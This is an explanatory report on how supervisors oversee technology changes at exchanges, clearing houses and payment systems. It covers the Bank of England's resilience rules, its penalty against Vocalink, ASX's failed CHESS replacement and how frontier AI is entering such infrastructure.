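# Supervising frontier AI in critical infrastructure: lessons from technology changes at exchanges and clearing houses

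## How market infrastructure works and where frontier AI enters it

Market infrastructure consists of the exchanges, clearing houses, settlement systems and payment systems that handle trades and payments. Few people deal with them directly, but wages, pensions and share purchases depend on them. In the United Kingdom, the securities depository settles more than £1 trillion of transactions a day and payment systems carry more than £400 billion, according to the Bank of England (2026), which supervises both. These services run on software, some of it decades old, and operators sometimes have to replace a system that the service cannot run without. Financial supervisors have overseen many such replacements, leaving a public record of rules, expert reviews, inquiries and penalties.

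The record of technology changes at exchanges and clearing houses can now also inform the supervision of frontier AI, which operators of critical services are adopting in finance and elsewhere. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models and the agents that companies build on them. An agent is a program in which a model takes a series of steps towards a goal, using other software to do so. How well the controls for ordinary software suit these systems depends on what the infrastructure does and where the AI is used within it.

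### One trade, from order to settlement

Suppose an investor in Sydney asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares in a company. The broker sends the order to an exchange, whose computers keep a running list of offers to buy and sell. When a buying price meets a selling price, the exchange matches the two orders to create a trade. The buyer's broker then owes money and the seller's broker owes shares, but they won't exchange them for a day or two. Without further protection, each would have to trust the other until then.

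The clearing house takes over that risk by becoming the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller, so each broker has a claim on the clearing house even if the other fails. In return, it collects collateral, known as margin, from every member. The clearing houses of ASX, Australia's main exchange group, held more than A$11 billion in margin in December 2025, according to *Inquiry into ASX Group* (Whitfield, Holman and Debelle, 2026), a review for the Australian markets regulator.

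Because the clearing house is now a party to every trade, it can also offset them against each other. This is netting. Take three brokers dealing in one company's shares on one day. A buys 1,000 shares from B at $10.00, B buys 800 from C at $10.10, and C buys 900 from A at $10.20. Settling the trades one by one would move 2,700 shares and $27,260. Netting leaves this:

| Broker | Shares bought | Shares sold | Net shares | Net cash |
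|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | receives 100 | pays $820 |
| B | 800 | 1,000 | delivers 200 | receives $1,920 |
| C | 900 | 800 | receives 100 | pays $1,100 |

Only 200 shares and $1,920 need to move, about 7% of the original amounts. A real market has far more trades to offset. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which clears and settles US share trades, puts the "capital efficiency" of its netting and clearing of those trades at 98–99%.

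Settlement completes the trade. The settlement system changes the record of who owns the shares, and a payment system moves the money. For Australian shares, a system called CHESS updates the ownership record in a batch that nets the day's obligations.

Failures at these steps have different consequences. If trading fails, investors cannot buy or sell and prices stop forming, but existing obligations stand. A failed software upgrade shut the ASX share market for a full day in November 2020.

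If clearing fails, the guarantee behind existing trades comes into doubt. If broker B collapses before settlement and the share price has risen to $11, the clearing house still owes A and C 100 shares each. It collects $1,920 from them, spends $2,200 buying 200 shares, and takes the missing $280 from B's margin. A clearing house whose systems are down cannot work out who owes what or call for more margin as prices move, so brokers have good reason to stop trading. Milder post-trade problems can also limit trading. In March 2020, when volumes surged at the start of the pandemic, CHESS reached its capacity, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) had to direct brokers to trade less.

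If settlement fails, buyers don't receive their shares and sellers don't receive cash that they may have promised to someone else. On 20 December 2024 a memory allocation fault stopped the CHESS batch from settling, according to the central bank's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 2025). Netting makes such a failure hard to fix manually, because every net position depends on all the trades it combines. Without the trade between B and C in the example, B would have to deliver 1,000 shares instead of 200.

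### Why there is often only one operator

For the same reason, clearing and settlement tend towards monopoly. Suppose one clearing house handled the trade between A and B and another handled the remaining two. The first would have to move 1,000 shares and the second 900, whereas a single clearing house would move only 200. Members of a divided market need more cash and collateral for the same business, so they tend to use a single provider. High fixed costs and the convenience of a single ownership record also favour monopoly.

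Trading is easier to divide between competitors. In the last quarter of 2025, ASX had 81.5% of Australian share trading and a rival exchange, Cboe, had 18.5%. Cboe's trades clear and settle through ASX, so Cboe is both a competitor and a customer. Whitfield and colleagues saw a potential conflict of interest in this and thought greater competition unlikely in the foreseeable future. They also found that ASX faces fewer outside constraints than its foreign peers. Larger markets in North America and Europe have more competition, and the state owns or influences several Asian monopolies. ASX is a listed company without that level of competition or state involvement. DTCC, unlike ASX, is owned and governed by its users.

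Monopoly matters for supervision because customers who dislike a risky upgrade cannot switch providers, and a regulator cannot easily threaten to close the only body able to settle a country's share trades. The regulator must therefore rely heavily on lesser sanctions.

### Supervisors, principles and tools

ASIC regulates Australia's exchanges and shares responsibility for clearing and settlement with the RBA, which focuses on financial stability. The RBA tries to oversee operators more closely the more important they are to the financial system, according to its *Payments System Board Annual Report* (2025). In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England supervises clearing houses, the securities depository and the main payment systems, while the Financial Conduct Authority supervises exchanges. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates DTCC's clearing subsidiaries.

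National standards for clearing and settlement largely follow the *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), written jointly by CPSS (a central bank committee since renamed CPMI) and IOSCO (the international body of securities regulators). The principles cover systemically important payment systems, depositories, settlement systems, clearing houses and trade data repositories, but not exchanges.

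Principle 17 deals with operational risk. An operator should identify plausible sources of failure, inside and outside the organisation, and reduce their impact through its systems, policies, procedures and controls. Its continuity plan should allow critical computer systems to resume within two hours of a disruption and settlement to finish by the end of the same day, even in extreme circumstances. The principle also covers risks between an operator and its members, suppliers and other infrastructures.

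Such a plan is easier to write than to carry out. CPMI and IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of PFMI* (2021) surveyed 38 operators from 29 jurisdictions. Almost all reported plans designed to meet the two-hour aim, but their detailed answers gave reason for doubt. A few did not explicitly aim for two hours even after a physical disaster. One acknowledged that its backup site did not have a distinct risk profile from its main site. Some had only manual, paper-based alternatives for urgent transactions, and others had backup sites within commuting distance of the main one, so a single event could keep the staff of both sites away. The reviewers recorded a "serious issue of concern", their most serious category. Because the answers were anonymous, they could not tell any supervisor which operator had the problem.

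An operator provides better evidence by running from its second site. DTCC moved every production system from Brooklyn to Dallas in January 2026 and back in March. This planned exercise was easier than a sudden failure would be, but it tested far more than a questionnaire can. A second site still offers little protection against a defect in new software if both sites run the same version.

To influence what an operator does, supervisors have seven main tools:

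- Rules set standards for every operator of a given kind; the Bank of England's Fundamental Rules, in force since July 2026, were the first use of its new rule-making power.
- Approval in advance obliges an operator to wait for the supervisor before making a change, as DTCC's subsidiaries did before moving core services to a public cloud.
- Licence conditions attach specific duties to one operator's permission to do business.
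- Expert reviews bring in an outsider to examine a project or an organisation and report to the supervisor.
- Directions are binding orders to do, or stop doing, a particular thing.
- Capital charges make an operator set aside more of its own money while a weakness remains, and ASX accepted one of A$150 million in December 2025.
- Penalties punish a breach after the event, such as the £11.9 million that the payments company Vocalink had to pay for failing to comply fully with a Bank of England direction.

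Reviewing a company more often does not guarantee that it will improve. Between January 2020 and the end of the inquiry, ASX was the subject of more than 120 reports on its governance, capability, culture and risk management. Whitfield and colleagues concluded that the cycle of reviews had overwhelmed the company, and that it had fallen into fixing visible shortcomings without fixing their causes.

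### Four ways in for frontier AI

Operators already use frontier AI to write and test their software. DTCC (2026) announced in April that it was using AI tools from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to speed up software development and testing, and was piloting AWS agents across the whole development process. In the same announcement, DTCC described rebuilding many of its core clearing and settlement systems. At the New York Stock Exchange, developers use Anthropic's Claude models to write code, tests and documentation, according to American Banker's *How the New York Stock Exchange deploys Anthropic's Claude*. They have also used Claude to build a reference version of a settlement ledger for tokenised shares (digital versions of shares on a blockchain).

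This work still produces ordinary code. People can read it, test it and refuse to release it, so the established controls on software changes apply in principle, but the volume of code makes them difficult to apply. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey of 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators, found that software engineering was the industry's most mature use of AI, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment. The Centre warned that the quantity and speed of AI-written code were making manual review increasingly ineffective. When one model writes both a program and its tests, an error in its interpretation of the requirement may appear in both, and the tests may then pass. Supervisors would want to know how much of the core code at DTCC and the exchange now comes from AI, but neither gave a figure.

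Exchanges and clearing houses also use AI in daily operations. The New York exchange has built agents that review proxy filings, check company filings to the SEC and classify news. DTCC reports more than 150 active uses of AI, including projects to process documents on corporate actions such as dividends, share splits and takeovers. DTCC's *Revolutionizing the Financial Markets with AI* describes its first generative AI tool for clients, an assistant for its risk calculator. None of these tools matches orders, computes net positions or moves securities, but they can still do damage. For example, a tool that misread the terms of a dividend could put wrong entitlements into many accounts.

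This use of AI is harder to reconcile with the go-live decision, the formal step at which an operator judges a new system ready for real use, because evidence from before a launch is less useful if the system can respond differently afterwards. At an online event that Anthropic hosted and American Banker covered, Sridhar Masam, the New York exchange's chief technology officer, said that its developers were used to building deterministic platforms, which give the same output for the same input. AI is probabilistic, and Masam concluded that accountability continues after launch, with staff monitoring behaviour and outcomes every day.

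Some AI comes in a supplier's product. DTCC chose to give staff across the organisation Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. In other cases the supplier adds AI to a platform its customers already run. Nasdaq, which sells technology to other financial firms as well as running exchanges, has built an agent layer into Calypso, its software for managing trades, according to Disrupts' *Nasdaq Calypso adds agentic AI layer to capital markets trade lifecycle*, an article based on the company's own announcement. An operator that treats such an addition as a routine update may never apply the checks it would use for a new system. Many firms would also depend on the same few developers. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on outside models, and 76% used OpenAI's.

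Frontier AI also enters market infrastructure through attackers, who don't need an operator's approval to use it. The Bank of England wrote in June 2026 that AI lets them do reconnaissance, trick staff, find software flaws and write malware with greater scale, precision and speed. It advised operators to assume that an attack will succeed and to keep investing in recovery, so that they stay within their impact tolerances, the limits they set on how long a service may be down. The Bank cited no AI-driven attack that had stopped a UK clearing house or payment system, so its warning is based on what the models can do and not yet on a loss. Operators that decline to use AI still have to prepare for attackers who use it.

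It is harder to tell how much independence firms give these systems. In the Cambridge survey, published in April 2026, 52% of financial firms were adopting agents in some form, though more than half of those were still running pilots. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of capital markets firms had generative AI in production by late November, though autonomy was still limited. Both surveys cover finance broadly, and clearing houses may well be more cautious. The limit on autonomy is a deployment choice, which firms can change much faster than they can replace a settlement system.

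Four questions matter for any change to a critical system: who could stop it, on what evidence, what happened when that evidence was wrong, and what the supervisor did next. In DTCC's move to the cloud, the SEC could have objected, and its evidence was a formal proposal from the clearing subsidiaries, which it reviewed before giving its notice of no objection in June 2025. It is too early to answer the last two questions. DTCC's announcement mentions no comparable approval for the AI tools that now help to write and test its software.

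## The Bank of England's resilience rules and the Vocalink penalty

The Bank of England's resilience rules apply all the time, unlike the SEC's review of DTCC's move to the cloud, which covered a single change. The rules start from the service that users receive. An operator has to decide how much disruption to that service its users and the wider system could bear, and then show that it could recover within that limit after a severe failure.

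### From a service to a limit

The Bank of England's *Operational Resilience part of the Code of Practice*, in force since March 2022, is binding on companies that run payment systems and on the technology suppliers that the Treasury has placed under the Bank's supervision. The Bank has separate but similar expectations for clearing houses and the securities depository.

An operator begins by naming its important business services. For a payment system, these are services whose disruption could threaten the transfer of payments or the safety and efficiency of the system. Cash withdrawals might be one. According to the Bank of England's original guidance on the rules, *Operational Resilience* (2021), an operator should consider its market share, the number and value of its payments, how many people rely on the service and how easily they could use another.

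The operator then sets an impact tolerance for each service, at the point where further disruption would threaten the payment system. The tolerance must include a length of time. The Bank doubted that time alone was enough, so it also asked for at least one other measure, such as the number of users affected. An impact tolerance is therefore broader than the two-hour recovery aim in the international principles, although payment operators must take that aim into account. A technology supplier bases its tolerances on its obligations to the payment operators, which are usually contractual.

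The operator then maps each service by documenting the people, processes, technology, facilities and information it needs, including anything outside suppliers provide. A good map can show that two apparently separate services depend on the same database or engineer.

Once the map is done, the operator tests each service against "extreme but plausible" scenarios of different kinds, severities and lengths. The Bank's guidance described these tests as scenario analyses, so an operator could do some of them on paper. If a service would or might miss its tolerance, the operator has to explain why and say what it will do about it. The board approves the services, the tolerances and the written record of the whole exercise, which the Bank can ask to see.

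All this work supports one duty, which is to take "all reasonable actions" to stay within tolerance in an extreme but plausible disruption. Operators had until 31 March 2025 to meet it. The Bank replaced its guidance in June 2026, but the amendments to the code that took effect that month changed only how the code applies to foreign companies (Bank of England, 2026).

### A two-hour limit and a longer recovery

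Suppose an operator runs instant transfers between bank accounts. Its board has set a tolerance of two hours or 500,000 delayed payments, whichever comes first. In the test scenario, a faulty software release corrupts the payment records at both its data centres. The figures are invented.

| Recovery step | Time needed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault and assemble the incident team | 15 min | 15 min |
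| Find the cause and decide to restore from backup | 30 min | 45 min |
| Restore the records from a clean backup | 55 min | 1 h 40 min |
| Reconcile the restored records with the banks | 40 min | 2 h 20 min |
| Test the system and reconnect the banks | 20 min | 2 h 40 min |

Even if every step goes to plan, recovery takes 40 minutes longer than the tolerance allows. The operator's second data centre doesn't help, because the records there are corrupt too. On an ordinary day, with 180,000 payments an hour, 480,000 would be waiting by the end, just under the separate limit of 500,000 delayed payments. On a payday with 300,000 an hour, the operator would reach that limit after 1 hour 40 minutes.

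Faster storage might cut the restoration to 25 minutes, for a total of 2 hours 10 minutes. If the banks also prepared their own records in the meantime, reconciliation might take 15 minutes and the total would fall to 1 hour 45 minutes. That would meet the time limit, but on a payday 525,000 payments would still be waiting. The operator would have to shorten another step or find a way to keep processing payments during the repair.

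It could also raise the tolerance to three hours and 900,000 payments. The gap would disappear without any change to the system.

### Who decides how much disruption is bearable

Members of Parliament warned of this danger before the rules existed. The Treasury Committee published *IT Failures in the Financial Services Sector* in 2019 after a year-long inquiry. According to a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *Treasury Committee and operational resilience in financial services*, the committee wanted regulators to give firms guidance on the maximum tolerable impact and not to let them set their own tolerances too high.

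The Bank and the other two financial regulators welcomed the report in January 2020 and agreed that better resilience would reduce IT failures (Treasury Committee, *Government Response to Committee’s Second Report of Session 2019*). The rules that followed in 2021 still let each operator choose its own tolerance figures, and the Bank proposed no specific measures. However, an operator must base its tolerance on the harm to the payment system, not on how quickly it can conveniently recover.

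The Bank of England has added two checks. It reported to Parliament in June 2026 that it had examined how operators had set their tolerances in earlier rounds of self-assessment. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, has also set its own tolerance for critical payments, according to the Bank's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*.

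There is a reasonable case for letting operators set their own tolerances first, since they know their services best and one figure would not suit both cash withdrawals and large interbank payments. But the code does not require them to show their records to anyone except the Bank, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a tolerance is strict or lenient. How strict the tolerances are depends largely on whether the Bank is willing to reject a figure.

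### What the Bank asked for in 2025 and 2026

Operators had four years' notice of the March 2025 deadline, but eleven months before it, the Bank of England said payment firms had to work much harder to be ready, according to Reuters' *Bank of England tells payment firms to step up disruption mitigation plans* (2024). After the deadline, the Bank found that operators had generally made progress, but unevenly. It did not name those that were behind.

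The Bank's latest review concentrated on recovery from severe cyberattacks and long failures at suppliers. It asked operators to make their scenarios harsher and to involve members and suppliers in the tests. Operators should be able to restore critical data from backups that nobody can alter, rebuild their main applications and switch to a third site or a stand-in service. If a supplier fails, the options include moving to another provider or using a manual process that staff could sustain. An operator that cannot stay within tolerance needs a clear, timely and funded plan to put this right. The demand for funding is useful because a plan without a budget can go unimplemented for years.

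The Bank also wants the most critical parts of a service to run at a minimum level during recovery, even in the harshest scenarios. For the invented operator, that might mean a simple separate system that carries only the most urgent payments. This system would limit the damage if the recovery estimates proved wrong, though it would not restore the full service any sooner. The Bank is now analysing outages that last several days, partly because frontier AI has made attackers more capable.

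The Bank also reviewed large technology programmes, particularly their design and the migration from old systems to new ones. It warned that an operator's controls may not keep up with changes in how the operator works, and that a new system may make the operator more dependent on suppliers.

New reporting rules will apply from 18 March 2027. The Bank of England (2026) made the version for clearing houses and securities depositories in March. It requires an operator to notify the Bank when it enters into or significantly changes an arrangement with a supplier whose failure could threaten its service, and to submit a register of these arrangements every year. The registers will help the authorities decide which suppliers need direct oversight.

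An operator must report an incident as soon as practicable if it reasonably believes the incident could disrupt an important business service for a prolonged period or threaten financial stability. It then updates the report when circumstances change, and completes it within 30 working days of fixing the problem, or 60 at the latest. If it learns that it may have given the Bank false or incomplete information, it must say so immediately.

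According to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2026), operators objected that an earlier draft, which covered any incident that "could" have such effects, would produce too many reports. The Bank added the test of reasonable belief, removed many data fields and replaced three forms with one. Some respondents also doubted that the benefits justified the cost, but none supplied figures, and the Bank kept its own estimate. The Bank expects to receive about as many incident notifications as it does now, so any improvement would come from better and more consistent information.

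These rules fit AI imperfectly. An operator that came to rely on an outside model for a critical service would have to notify the Bank. However, the Bank's examples of a significant change concern the scope of the service, the handling of sensitive data, the location of storage, the supplier's ownership or finances, and a change of supplier or key subcontractor. A developer that replaced one model with another under the same contract might make none of these changes, even if the new model behaved differently. If an AI agent corrupted customers' records, that would count as an operational incident under the rules, but they would require the operator to report it only if the operator saw a risk of prolonged disruption or of harm to financial stability. The incident rules do not cover near misses, although the Bank's Fundamental Rules still oblige operators to disclose anything the Bank would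 reasonably expect to know.

### How Vocalink came to treat the work as done

The Bank lacked accurate information in the Vocalink case. Vocalink, owned by Mastercard, runs the technology behind three UK payment systems: Bacs (which carries salaries and direct debits), Faster Payments and the LINK cash machine network. In November 2020 a consultant completed a review that found weaknesses in Vocalink's systems and controls, according to the *Final Notice* (2025), the Bank's formal explanation of the penalty. The notice does not describe the individual weaknesses.

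Vocalink began a repair programme in December 2020 and divided it into milestones. On 16 June 2021 the Bank issued a direction under section 191 of the Banking Act 2009, requiring Vocalink to carry out the review's recommendations, to the Bank's satisfaction, by 31 January 2022. The Bank also said that an expert would check the result.

The programme had therefore begun six months before the direction it now had to satisfy, and Vocalink did not redesign it to fit. At a meeting that June, the Bank asked how the company would stop the scope from shrinking as teams worked through the milestones. Vocalink replied that it expected no changes. By September its risk function, the staff who challenge the business teams, could find no evidence that the programme covered everything in the direction. They warned the risk committee that an outside check would probably find some controls not yet properly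 established. The company carried on without adequately rethinking its approach.

Business teams removed or narrowed parts of the programme, often without involving the risk function, and Vocalink did not give the Bank enough detail about the changes. In September the Bank and Vocalink had agreed to judge success by whether the company had reduced its risks to a level it would accept. But nobody had measured those risks at the start, so the risk function could not say how far they had fallen.

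Four sets of reviewers examined the work. The Bank's notice calls the two outside firms that Vocalink hired Consultant A and Consultant B.

| Reviewer | Main question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, February 2022 | Are the controls for key risks well designed? | Largely to plan, but the required fixes for several milestones were missing |
| Consultant A, March 2022 | Did Vocalink complete its milestones, with evidence? | Yes, although several had changed from their original description |
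| Consultant B, November 2021 to February 2022 | Do the repairs work? | Significant improvements, but "serious un-remediated issues" |
| Independent expert, May 2022 | Did Vocalink comply with the direction? | No |

Consultant B's reports could have corrected the company's view in time, but only a few people in the business teams received them. The most critical report arrived on 14 February 2022, two weeks before the final deadline. Its readers saw at once that it made the programme look like a failure, but they did not send it to the board, the risk function or internal audit.

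The board received more positive reports. In January the risk function, despite its earlier doubts, reported a "high degree of confidence" that Vocalink would meet the direction. A senior executive told the risk committee that Consultant A had found no problems so far. The board approved the programme as complete, apart from two milestones, and the Bank extended the deadline to 28 February. That day, Vocalink wrote to the Bank saying it had finished every milestone and met the direction. Vocalink had relied heavily on Consultant A, whose final report came six days later.

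The Bank did not accept the letter as proof. On 18 March it required Vocalink to appoint an independent expert, using a separate power in section 195 of the Act. When the expert asked for details of the testing, staff in the business teams left out Consultant B's critical reports. They wrote internally that sharing the material "could take us places we may not want to or need to go".

Even without those reports, the expert concluded in the draft of 31 May that Vocalink had not complied, and blamed an unrealistic scope and timeline and overcommitted executives. Three weeks later Vocalink's lawyers found some of the missing reports, and the company gave them to the Bank. The person who had signed the letter of 28 February said they would not have signed it had they known.

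The expert's review changed Vocalink's course more than any of the other checks. The board took up the findings within a week, and the Bank agreed to do without a final report so that the company could put its resources into repairs. The expert had two advantages over most of the earlier reviewers: the expert had to report to the Bank as well as to Vocalink, and was instructed to compare the work with the direction itself. Internal audit and Consultant A had mainly compared it with Vocalink's own plan.

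The timetable may also have contributed. The Bank's original deadline gave Vocalink seven and a half months, while the expert thought the whole programme should probably have taken two years. Consultant A attributed some of the altered milestones partly to lack of time. The Bank had told Vocalink that it wanted lasting repairs, "not just for the deadline", but a short deadline gives a company a reason to redefine the work so that it can finish in time.

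### From £20 million to £11.9 million

The Bank announced the penalty on 9 July 2025, more than three years after the missed deadline. It was the first time that the Bank had fined a market infrastructure firm, according to the Bank of England. Its penalty policy has five steps:

| Step | The Bank's decision | Resulting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove any profit from the breach | No evidence of profit | £0 |
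| Assess seriousness | Serious, given Vocalink's role and its management failures | £20 million |
| Adjust for conduct | 15% off for admissions, cooperation and spending on repairs | £17 million |
| Adjust for deterrence | No increase | £17 million |
| Adjust for settlement or hardship | 30% off for early settlement | £11.9 million |

Applying the percentages is simple arithmetic, but the £20 million starting point is a judgement. The Bank of England said it considered Vocalink's key position in national payments, the weaknesses in its governance and its financial strength, but it gave no formula another operator could use to estimate its own penalty.

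### Why the Bank could prove this breach

Vocalink said the problems had "no impact on the service" to UK consumers and businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard’s Vocalink Fined $16 Million for UK Compliance Failure*. Under section 196 of the Act, failing to comply with a direction is itself a compliance failure. The Bank therefore needed to show that it had given the direction and that Vocalink had not finished the required work by 28 February 2022. It did not have to prove harm to users, though harm might have affected the size of the penalty.

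A case about poor resilience would be harder to prove. Breaking the code is also a compliance failure, and the Bank of England can respond with the same sanctions, including fines, management bans and, in some circumstances, closure. But it would have to prove that an operator had not taken "all reasonable actions" to stay within tolerance. The operator could reply that the disruption was too extreme to be plausible, or that a further precaution would have cost too much. Even an outage longer than the tolerance would not prove a breach, because a company can act reasonably and still fail. The invented operator, for example, could dispute that a recovery in 2 hours 10 minutes broke the rules if it had bought its faster storage and was waiting for the banks to prepare their records.

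The Bank could not have applied that duty to Vocalink's failure in any case, because the code took effect a month after the missed deadline. Operators then had three more years to comply in full.

The direction still left room for dispute. Vocalink, or at least its board, had believed that finishing the milestones was enough, and it took an expert's report to show otherwise. The Bank avoided a contested case because the company later made admissions. An order to restore a named service from backup within two hours, with an observer present, would be easier to check than an order to carry out a consultant's recommendations. But it would also cover less, since a company could pass the test without fixing its management problems.

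Other UK regulators also fine firms for not complying with directions. In February 2026, the Payment Systems Regulator fined Bank of Ireland (UK) £3,779,300 for breaching one of its directions (*Decision Notice*, 2026).

A supervisor has to know about a weakness before it can order a company to fix it. The Bank of England announced its plan to issue the Vocalink direction in a letter about its annual review of the company. The Bank says it has since moved to formal reviews every two years for all the operators it supervises, to reduce the burden on both sides. Between reviews, it will depend more on what operators choose to tell it.

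## Australia's first CHESS replacement: the failed project, the expert review and the court penalty

ASX gave investors and customers an inaccurate account of its project to replace CHESS, the system that clears and settles Australian share trades. The project was much bigger than the repair programme that Vocalink had described inaccurately to its supervisor. ASX worked on the replacement for almost seven years before abandoning the design in November 2022 and writing off about A$250 million. In July 2026 a court ordered the company to pay A$20.5 million because it had told the market, nine months before abandoning the design, that the project was "progressing well".

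### Why ASX chose a distributed ledger

CHESS, the Clearing House Electronic Subregister System, keeps a register of shareholdings. ASX has run it since about 1994. The software is written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, according to *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*, part of an Australian parliamentary committee's report on the failed project.

In January 2016 ASX chose Digital Asset, a two-year-old American company, to design a replacement using a distributed ledger. A distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, is a record that several computers hold jointly and extend only when they agree on the new entry. ASX's ledger would be private, open only to firms that ASX admitted.

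ASX's chief executive at the time, Elmer Funke Kupper, complained that clearing and settlement had seen very little innovation in 20 years, and he wanted to redesign the old processes rather than copy them into new software. ASX hoped that a shared ledger would cut brokers' administrative costs and let trades settle in near real time. According to ASX's *Response to Question on Notice*, a set of answers to the committee, ASX paid A$14.9 million for a first phase of development, 5% of Digital Asset, and a conditional right to buy more shares and appoint a director. ASX therefore had a financial interest in the success of a supplier whose work it had to judge.

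ASX made its final choice in December 2017, after two years of tests with Digital Asset. It said the tests had confirmed its confidence in the technology's capacity, security and resilience. ASIC had published guidance that year asking anyone who planned to use a distributed ledger how far the system could grow. ASIC later told the committee that ASX's leaders had backed their own judgement without much consultation, and used the word "hubris". ASX had held more than 60 workshops for over 100 organisations, but mainly to find out what users wanted from a new system.

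Digital Asset wrote the application, the software that would do the work of CHESS. From 2019 VMware, a large American software company, supplied the ledger beneath the application. ASX paid 64% of its spending on outside vendors to Digital Asset and 2% to EY, the accounting firm that reviewed how ASX was running the project.

### The plan and what became of it

The earliest go-live date in the court's account is April 2021, although the RBA counted an earlier target of late 2020. In March 2020 ASX announced a delay, citing the pandemic, users' feedback, requests for changes and its own readiness. In October it set a new date of April 2023, partly because record trading in March had shown that the market needed more capacity.

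ASX intended to move the whole market in a single cutover, as it explained in ASX's *CHESS replacement assessment of implementation options for cutover*. Brokers, share registries and software companies therefore had to build and test their own connections in time for the same day. They worked from the plan that ASX published in October 2020. The judge in the later court case, Markovic (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)*, set out its main milestones:

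| Milestone | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Last code releases to the development environment | June and September 2021 | One combined release, on 27 September 2021 |
| First industry test environment opens to software providers | End of November 2021 | Opened on 30 November with reduced scope |
| Second test environment opens to CHESS users | April 2022 | Opened in April; ASX had planned a reduced scope |
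| Software providers gain accreditation | April to July 2022 | ASX planned to start with a reduced scope |
| CHESS users finish testing | November 2022 | ASX stopped the project that month |
| Two market-wide rehearsals | By December 2022 and February 2023 | Never took place |
| Go-live | April 2023 | Never took place |

The distinction between functional and non-functional requirements helps explain what "reduced scope" meant. Functional requirements describe what software must do, such as registering a trade. Non-functional requirements describe how quickly and reliably it must do so, and under what load, because software that registers ten trades correctly can still fail when it has to register ten million.

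ASX had promised that the first test environment would be "functionally complete" and have "production level performance". It repeated the promise in July 2021, when Digital Asset was already running late. On about 24 November the project's steering group accepted that the environment would not meet all its entry criteria and decided to open it anyway, as "effectively a 'beta' version". The group argued that the criteria were better suited to a system about to go live than to a first test environment.

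Opening the stage incomplete made some sense, because software providers could start testing with most of the functions in place. But ASX still had to deliver the missing parts before April 2023, and it planned to open the next two stages incomplete as well. Project managers call this "shifting right" because, on a chart where time runs from left to right, unfinished work moves towards a fixed end date.

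In a draft plan of about 7 December 2021, Digital Asset did not expect to deliver a fully functional application, tuned for performance, until November 2022. Software providers would then have had the application for about five months before go-live, instead of the roughly 17 months in ASX's plan. It would have arrived in the month when users were due to finish testing it, and four months after the software providers were due to complete their accreditation.

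ASX rejected the draft within two weeks and asked for earlier dates. ASX had changed what the test environment contained, so opening it on schedule was now weak evidence of progress. Vocalink's business teams had also changed what their milestones included.

### What Accenture examined

ASX confirmed in May 2022 that it would miss its April 2023 go-live date. In August it told users that the application needed more work than expected to meet its requirements for scalability and resilience, and that it would commission an outside review (ASX, *CHESS replacement project update*, 2022). It no longer expected to go live before late 2024 (Finextra, *ASX calls in Accenture to assess CHESS replacement project*).

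The consulting firm Accenture spent 12 weeks on the review. It read project documents, interviewed staff at ASX and Digital Asset, examined a sample of the code and assessed Digital Asset's latest delivery plan. ASX was the client, but ASIC had EY check the terms of the work, and the regulators received every document that Accenture gave ASX, including drafts. This meant that nobody at ASX could have restricted an awkward draft to a small group, which is what happened to Consultant B's reports at Vocalink.

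Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) covered the application and its interaction with the ledger, but not the ledger itself, the physical infrastructure or the data migration. Accenture started from six "core issues" that ASX and Digital Asset had already identified, and warned that the causes of those issues might be producing problems elsewhere.

### Why the design struggled with scale

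When a broker trades one company's shares all day, every trade changes the same record of that broker's holding. In the new system, the application sent each change to a client node, a computer that gives access to the ledger, which passed it on to the ledger. The ledger's computers had to agree on the change before the result travelled back. Accenture called the time this round trip took latency. If a second change to the same record began before the first had finished, the second would fail and have to start again, a problem Accenture called contention.

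Suppose, for illustration, that a round trip takes a fifth of a second and one record needs 50,000 changes. Making them one at a time would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Adding computers would not help, because each change has to wait for the one before. Sending the changes in batches of 500 would reduce the number of trips to 100 and the total time to 20 seconds, if each batch took no longer than a single change.

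Digital Asset did use batches, but they caused new problems. The ledger limited the size of a message, and Daml, Digital Asset's programming language, limited the size of an object on the ledger. Transactions that exceeded either limit would fail. If only some batches in a group succeeded, staff might have to repair the records by hand. Batching also did not remove all the contention, so some processes still had to run one step at a time.

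Settlement, the system's central task, was especially vulnerable because CHESS nets a day's trades and settles the resulting obligations together. Accenture reported that settlement failed at loads above 100,000 transactions, either because of the data or because it ran out of time. That figure is not comparable with the number of daily trades, because netting leaves far fewer obligations to settle. Accenture rated three of the six core issues as both highly critical and hard to resolve: the records of holdings, batch settlement and other bulk processes.

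The RBA understood in 2022 that the software could process then-current volumes in normal circumstances, though ASX had identified several situations that might cause bottlenecks or delays.

Accenture also questioned the purpose of the ledger. Agreement among many computers is valuable when no single party keeps the authoritative record, but in this market ASX keeps it. Accenture described ASX as "the central source of truth and final arbiter of outcomes", a role that removed many of the technology's benefits. ASX was using the ledger mainly for resilience, and the ledger added delay and complexity. Users gained little from having nearly all the business rules run on the ledger, because they received only a snapshot of the results. Accenture recommended that ASX consider moving some of the processing off the ledger.

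The code was good but would have been difficult to maintain. Accenture found consistent, reusable patterns and half as many lines as the old system needed for similar functions, and did not blame the code for the core issues. But few programmers know the languages involved, and the parts depended so heavily on one another that changing one could disturb others. The application also shut down when certain business errors occurred. Staff could wipe and reload the data in the test environment, but they could never do that with the real ownership records of a national share market.

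By September 2022, Digital Asset had delivered 63% of the application to ASX for testing, and ASX had validated 54% of the components. The 63% figure made the project look closer to completion than it was, because Digital Asset had yet to deliver 77% of the non-functional capabilities. Fixing the core issues would also disturb about 45% of the functional components already in testing, so ASX would have to test those again.

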